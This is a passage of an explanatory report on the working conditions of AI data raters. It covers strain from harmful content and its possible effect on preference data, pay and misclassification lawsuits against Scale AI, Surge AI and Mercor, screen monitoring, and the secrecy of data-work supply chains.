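The paper describes two ways strain could affect preference data. Raters might carry it over from safety labelling to preference comparisons, or the comparisons might involve abuse or self-harm. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it does not show that the same people also compared chatbot answers. The paper's values for f and δ are illustrative rather than measured.

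How strain would change ratings is also uncertain. A tired rater might prefer short replies, and one who has read hundreds of descriptions of violence might become numb and call fewer of them harmful. PluriHarms raters gave inconsistent harm scores in an ordinary research study, so a changed rating alone is not a sign of strain.

The paper's audit starts with finished models. Researchers would put 200 prompts to each model, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety questions, and collect at least five answers to each prompt. They would then measure features such as the balance between validation and redirection:

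ratio = (V + 1) / (R + 1)

V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings, and R is the number that introduce coping strategies, resources or solutions. A reply with five affirming sentences and one that suggests a helpline scores 3, while a reply with two of each scores 1. If the hypothesis is right, affected models should have high ratios on distressing prompts but not on neutral ones.

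A high ratio would not show that strained raters caused it, since a company may want a warm chatbot. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. Because GPT-4o supplied preference judgements for Tülu 3, the pilot can test the measurements but not the effect of working conditions on people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this limit and call for data on individual raters or controlled experiments.

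A vendor could begin by checking its own records to see whether raters choose more comforting replies after a run of disturbing prompts than before it, allowing for changes in topic, model and guidelines. It would be more conclusive to run an experiment in which some raters do distressing work and others do neutral work before they all judge the same answers. But this would expose people to the harm being studied, and the paper notes that such studies would need ethical review.

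### Consent, limits and care afterwards

A worker can't give informed consent to "content review" without knowing what the content is. A vendor may have good reason to hide its client's name, such as protecting an unreleased product, but it can still describe the worst material, how often it appears and what the work is for. The purpose matters to people who write harmful prompts. Workers who have to ask a chatbot how to hurt a woman in a photograph may find the task easier to accept if they know that it teaches the chatbot to refuse. They may still not want to do it, so they need to know what it involves before they start.

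Consent also depends on how much pay a worker loses by refusing. Sama's junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus roughly $70 for explicit content. A labeller who moved to other work would lose nearly 30% of their pay. Paying extra for unpleasant work is fair, but it makes opting out harder for the workers who most need the money. Sama could have guaranteed the bonus for a few months after a transfer. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to warn workers about the content, let them opt out, provide treatment and investigate complaints.

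A limit on exposure has to account for the length and severity of passages as well as their number. Seventy passages of 1,000 words contain far more text than 250 of 100 words. Limits can also leave a model with too little training data, as DeepMind suspected had happened with some of Sparrow's rules.

Symptoms may last longer than a contract or appear only after it ends. The medical monitoring that Outlier's contractors want would address this, and a client could pay for it in advance. If OpenAI had set aside 5% of the $200,000 it agreed to pay Sama, each of the three dozen workers would have had about $280 for later care, slightly more than a junior labeller's monthly basic pay and bonus. That might not cover long treatment, but the money would not depend on whether Sama kept the contract.

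### What model graders leave for people

Replacing people with model graders can greatly reduce how much harmful text people read. But if people are left with only the cases that are hard for models to grade, their work may be worse.

Suppose 100,000 passages need labels, 10% of them are disturbing and each labeller reads 200 a day. The job takes 500 working days, and a labeller reads about 20 disturbing passages a day. If an automated grader handles 95,000 passages and sends on 5,000, of which 60% are disturbing, people read 3,000 disturbing passages in total instead of 10,000, but each labeller reads 120 a day. To keep the daily number at 20, the employer would have to spread the 3,000 over 150 working days and fill the rest of the time with other tasks, which would use up some of the savings.

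Difficult cases also need more thought. One Sama worker had to label an explicit story that began as a rape but later described the victim as taking part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. An automated grader might have spared her dozens of obvious passages that day, but it would probably still have sent her this one.

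Model graders would not necessarily remove the effects of strain from the data either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a model that has already learned a skewed preference can pass it on when judging answers for the next model. Developers would then find it harder to trace the preference to its source, because no human rater would have taken part in the later training.

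## Scale AI and Mercor: pay, employment status and monitoring

Scale AI and its younger rival Mercor treat their raters as independent contractors, who in California have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or rest breaks. Contractors have sued both, arguing that a company that sets their pay and monitors their screens is really their employer.

### From interview to removal

Applicants to Mercor start with a video interview conducted by an AI system, and a small percentage also have to share their screens, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes AI interviewers that assess a candidate's pacing, enunciation and use of "um" as well as their technical answers. How a candidate speaks is probably a poor guide to whether they would notice a mistake in a contract.

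Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. This doesn't show that it picks good raters, because automated interviews cost so little that a company can interview far more people than it needs.

Recruits sign a confidentiality agreement, install time-tracking software and wait for tasks. Thomas le Bonniec, who studied Scale's platform Outlier for two years, disputes that this is flexible work. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," he says in *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (The Straits Times).

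The writer circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes how a friend joined Outlier while studying mathematics and philosophy in Britain. He did two hours of unpaid onboarding and attended an hour-long webinar before his first project. For each task, he wrote a maths question with a single final answer. A model received that answer and tried to work out the reasoning behind it. When it made a mistake, he marked and corrected the first faulty line, and the model tried again from there, typically needing up to three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question and its answer.

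Outlier's terms let it close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason, and put payments on hold while it investigates a task. If it decides that someone broke the rules, it can keep "some or all amounts accrued", Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*.

### Advertised rates and actual pay

The best-paid listings are for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* and CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* quote some of the highest rates, while Infobae also gives Outlier's rates for work in poorer countries:

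| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry, for Mercor | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Dermatology, for Mercor | up to $250 | Mint |
| Medicine in the United States, for Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
| General review of AI search output, for Mercor | $50 | CBS News |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, for Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
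| Tagalog work in the Philippines, for Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

The American doctor designs and assesses complex heart cases, but Cook presents the doctor and the Tagalog speaker as doing the same work. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of profession and country on pay. Comparing two people who do the same task in different countries would isolate the effect of country. Scale does say that location partly determines its rates.

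Mercor told CBS News that its jobs pay an average of $105 an hour. It also says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per contractor per day, or roughly an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate. The two figures may cover different periods or people, but they suggest that the typical contractor either works short hours for Mercor or earns much less than $105 an hour.

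The mathematics student's advertised rate of $50 an hour applied only to writing questions. Reviewing other people's questions, which made up half the tasks, paid $25 an hour. If he split his time evenly between the two, he averaged $37.50. He also earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly, because Outlier considered it too easy. If a quarter of his writing hours went unpaid for this reason, his average fell to $31.25.

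The rule makes sense for a client that wants questions its model can't yet handle, but it puts the cost of failed attempts on the rater. It can also reward mistakes. If the rater's own answer is wrong, a model that reasons correctly won't reach it, so the question looks hard. Reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, but they earn half as much for their time.

Time limits can reduce pay further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that platforms cut pay when a task exceeds its time limit. A rater who earns $50 an hour and spends 60 minutes on a task with a 40-minute limit makes $33 if the platform pays only for the 40 minutes. One communications expert told Bianet that the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and her platform then withheld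 pay for assignments that took longer.

Some rates change before work begins. In 2024, a journalist received automated recruiting messages for Outlier that offered $21, $40 and then $25 an hour, according to Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary*. Workers on Reddit complained at the time about missing pay and onboarding that took days, though their posts can't show how common these problems were.

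Many raters still find the work worthwhile. The mathematics student earned more than he had from tutoring and could work between lectures. The communications expert enjoyed watching her earnings rise on a dashboard until the conditions changed. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who works about 30 hours a week through Mercor, told CBS News that she likes seeing the models improve, much as she would like seeing a student improve.

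### *McKinney v. Scale AI*

Steve McKinney, a former Scale contractor, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024, along with the staffing firm HireArt and several executives. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account by an employment law firm, explains that the case turned on California's ABC test. The state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions:

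- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** The worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

McKinney concentrated on the first two conditions. On control, he alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of contractors' computers, docked their pay when they exceeded its time estimates, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. On the second condition, Scale would have difficulty arguing that it merely connects freelancers with projects, because it sells the data they produce.

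Scale might have met the third condition for some people, such as a self-employed translator who also rates translations for several vendors. But that would not have been enough, because a company must meet every condition. Scale denied breaking the law and said its contributors were independent contractors.

The parties agreed to settle for $12.5 million, so these arguments did not go to trial. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale or its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court gave preliminary approval and set a hearing on final approval for 30 October 2026. Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled by 17 November.

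Lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million of the total, which would leave $8.3 million before other costs. Neither King & Siegel nor Infobae says how many people the settlement covers. The average payment would be about $830 with 10,000 claimants and about $166 with 50,000. Either amount might make up for a few days of unpaid training, but not for years of missed overtime pay.

King & Siegel sees the size of the settlement as a sign that Scale would have struggled to meet conditions A and B. The firm represents workers in such cases and invites readers to contact it, so it has an interest in that reading. Companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and Scale admitted nothing. The settlement pays contractors but does not decide whether they were employees.

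By October 2024, Scale was defending a federal suit in California over allegations that it had idled more than 500 contract workers without 60 days' notice, Inc. reports. In a later case, a woman alleged that she had no meal or rest breaks and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. She sued on the day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale, HireArt and Upwork, according to Gazetteer SF. The department enforces federal law, so its decision did not settle the claims under California's stricter test.

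### Suits against Surge AI, Mercor and others

Scale's competitors face similar claims. On 20 May 2025, annotators sued Surge AI in a California state court, alleging that it deliberately misclassified them and gained a "major windfall in labor costs" as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm says in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that it brought both this case and the December 2024 case against Scale after workers described unpaid training, unrealistic time limits and automated decisions they could not appeal.

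In July 2026, another proposed class action, filed in a California federal court, accused a company that recruits AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others. The suit again alleges that the company controls assignments, pay and methods (Morse, 2026). Students might have particular trouble meeting condition C, since few have an established business before they sign up.

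In *White v. Mercor*, a case in Texas, the plaintiffs say that Mercor misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers, sets their rates, controls their hours and deducts time before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration, where each person must bring a separate claim before a private arbitrator. A contractor owed $500 will rarely find that worthwhile, even with a good claim. According to Infobae, the court issued an order on Mercor's motions for arbitration and dismissal on 12 November 2026, but had not published the text by 16 November.

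Employee status would also leave some raters worse off. The law allows flexible hours for employees, but a company that has to pay for training and waiting time has a reason to hire fewer people and schedule them more tightly. The raters it kept would probably have steadier work, but students who want a few hours between lectures, or doctors who rate answers occasionally, might no longer get any work.

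### Mercor's projects

The professionals on these platforms do more than choose between answers. Infobae cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 people about the work. He says some write a prompt that the client's model gets wrong, along with an ideal answer and a rubric like those in HealthBench. Others grade answers with the rubric or grade the rubric itself. On some Mercor projects, one team plays the staff of an invented company, such as a mining firm that may enter the data-centre business, and writes a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. Another team uses these documents to create tasks that the model fails.

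Nearly all of Dzieza's interviewees said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One former copywriter was counting on the money from a well-paid project for a deposit on a flat, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. A graphic designer tagged videos for Meta at $21 an hour until Mercor ended the project, citing a change in its scope. Mercor then offered her the same job under another name at $16 an hour.

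In an article excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that she went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and was hired and fired on each. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

The interruptions have a business reason. Dzieza describes a developer that orders a batch of chemistry data, pauses to see whether it improves the model, and then changes the instructions, asks for only organic chemists, or switches to another vendor. The vendor's managers may learn of the change only shortly before the raters do. But this doesn't justify making the raters bear nearly all the cost. A vendor could guarantee each recruit a minimum number of paid hours and include that in its price, which would give developers a reason to plan their orders better.

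The interruptions probably affect the ratings too. Raters who have learned how a client wants hard cases judged may leave during a pause. A vendor can quickly replace them with people who have the same degree, but the new raters won't know what the first group learned from its mistakes.

### Monitoring

Outlier contractors told the Guardian that a program called Hubstaff takes screenshots of their browsers, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026). In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, alleging that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Le Bonniec's research group, DiPLab, found that the data could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

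Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company. noyb says Outlier repeats these checks without explanation and that the checks break EU rules on biometric data. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints none received an answer.

Scale called the claims unfounded. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices, workers consent to them, and it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately. Some projects use a separate tool that records time and screen activity, and workers turn it on themselves. If they must turn it on to join the project, their consent means only that they accepted a condition of getting work.

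Monitoring software measures activity more easily than thought, so a lawyer who spends ten minutes reading a clause before typing one sentence may look idle. Dzieza reports that at Mercor, a program called Insightful could mark time as unproductive, and the company could deduct that time from pay. A television writer who worried about losing the work switched the program off while he read instructions, and kept working without pay when he went over the target time.

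When raters underreport their time, the company's records become misleading. If a task takes 90 minutes but raters record only 60, the target looks realistic even if everyone is exceeding it, and the company may cut it again. A rater on $45 an hour who records 60 of those 90 minutes also earns only $30 per hour worked.

Bonuses can also hurt quality by rewarding speed. According to le Bonniec, workers said that Outlier had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have 7.2 minutes per task, and someone who worked 16 would have 4.8. That might be enough time to tag a simple image, but it leaves little time to check a long answer for errors.

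### Raters who use AI and those wrongly suspected of it

Vendors sell human judgement, so they forbid raters to have a chatbot do their work. Some raters do so anyway, and a Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI. Clients then pay expert rates for ratings that a chatbot produced. The problem may also be hard to notice, because the chatbot may make the same mistakes as the model it is supposed to correct.

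The vendors' own targets can encourage this. One of Dzieza's interviewees had to invent requests for business dashboards that a model would fail to carry out. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. The task still needed her judgement, but she no longer had time to do all of it herself. She turned off the tracker, asked two chatbots to help make her request harder, and had another make the result sound more human.

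Each check catches only some kinds of cheating. A face scan can expose someone who uses another person's account, but the vendor would have to check a medical licence to confirm that the account holder is a cardiologist. Screenshots may reveal a chatbot in a browser, but not one on a phone. A reviewer with enough time and knowledge may notice random ratings or a confident mistake.

A check for chatbot use can also flag honest raters. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 raters cheat by using a chatbot, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 45 cheats and about 48 honest raters, so more than half of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. That share is highest when cheating is rare, as it is when a vendor has recruited well.

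A vendor with thousands of people waiting for the job loses little by falsely accusing a rater, who may lose both future income and pay already earned. Raters often don't learn why they lost their work. Dzieza writes that people who lose their place on Surge's platform may log in and find no tasks. A Texan who had trained voice models there found that the support button no longer worked either. Such people can't tell whether the company suspects them of anything, so a count of complaints would miss many false accusations.

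A fairer system would tell raters what they are accused of, let them show drafts or explain their reasoning, and have someone other than the original reviewer decide. Vendors may worry that detailed explanations would teach cheats how to avoid detection. They could reduce that risk by paying suspected raters to do new tasks under supervision, instead of revealing how the detector works.

### Training a replacement

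Many raters worry that they are helping to automate their own profession. An artist told the Guardian that her work for Scale directly contributed to automating her dreams. A journalist quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* took annotation work to pay her bills but said it "did not sit well" with her.

Others think someone qualified should do the work. Palmer asks whether people want AI to be "good because it's being trained by good people, or not", and Mercor says that many of its experts feel responsible for making models accurate. This argument is strongest where bad output can hurt somebody, since a doctor who corrects a wrong dose may protect a patient. It is weaker for a screenwriter who fixes a clumsy transition, because the fix mainly makes the product a better substitute for screenwriters.

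One rater who refuses the work usually changes nothing, because the vendor hires the next applicant, but this doesn't show that the work as a whole is harmless. If most qualified screenwriters refused, developers would have to pay more, wait longer or accept worse data. Each writer who accepts gets the full fee, while any loss of work falls on the whole profession, including people who never took the job. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that workers may need union-like organisations to own their data collectively and stop companies from playing them off against each other.

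Contractors paid by the hour also stop earning when the work ends, although a developer can keep using their rubrics for years. This alone is not unfair, since many employees create things that outlast their wages. It matters more when the product competes for work with the people who helped make it. Royalties or a shared fund would then give contributors some protection.

It is uncertain whether rating work can replace the jobs it may eliminate. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls it a clear example of AI creating new work. Dzieza is less optimistic and, in a passage quoted by Longreads, argues that each gig lasts only until machines can imitate it. He interviewed a linguist who at first produced three or four rubrics a week for questions the model couldn't answer correctly. By late 2025 the linguist was lucky to produce one a week,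 and after the project ended he spent five months without work. His case shows that demand for one kind of rating can disappear quickly, but not that models had replaced linguists elsewhere.

### Secrecy and the chain of clients

Raters often don't know whose model they are training or what it is for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through the vendor Appen. A vendor could have told them the work was military without naming the unit.

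Confidentiality also weakens raters' bargaining position. Raters who can't name their projects or describe what they did have trouble proving their experience to another vendor. They may have to compete as beginners for every new project, even after years of work.

It also makes responsibility harder to trace. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found at least 30 data-work platforms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It argues that big technology companies influence working conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines, even when they don't employ the workers. A vendor controls pay, monitoring and dismissals more directly, but it may not be able to improve conditions much if its client will switch to a cheaper competitor.

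OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among Mercor's clients, but none is a party to *White v. Mercor*. They could require vendors to pay raters for time spent training and waiting, give notice before ending a project and let raters appeal against removal. This would raise the price of data and put a developer that acted alone at a disadvantage, which a common standard would reduce. At a 2024 meeting described by Cook, AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve, but no workers were present when the discussion turned to their representation.
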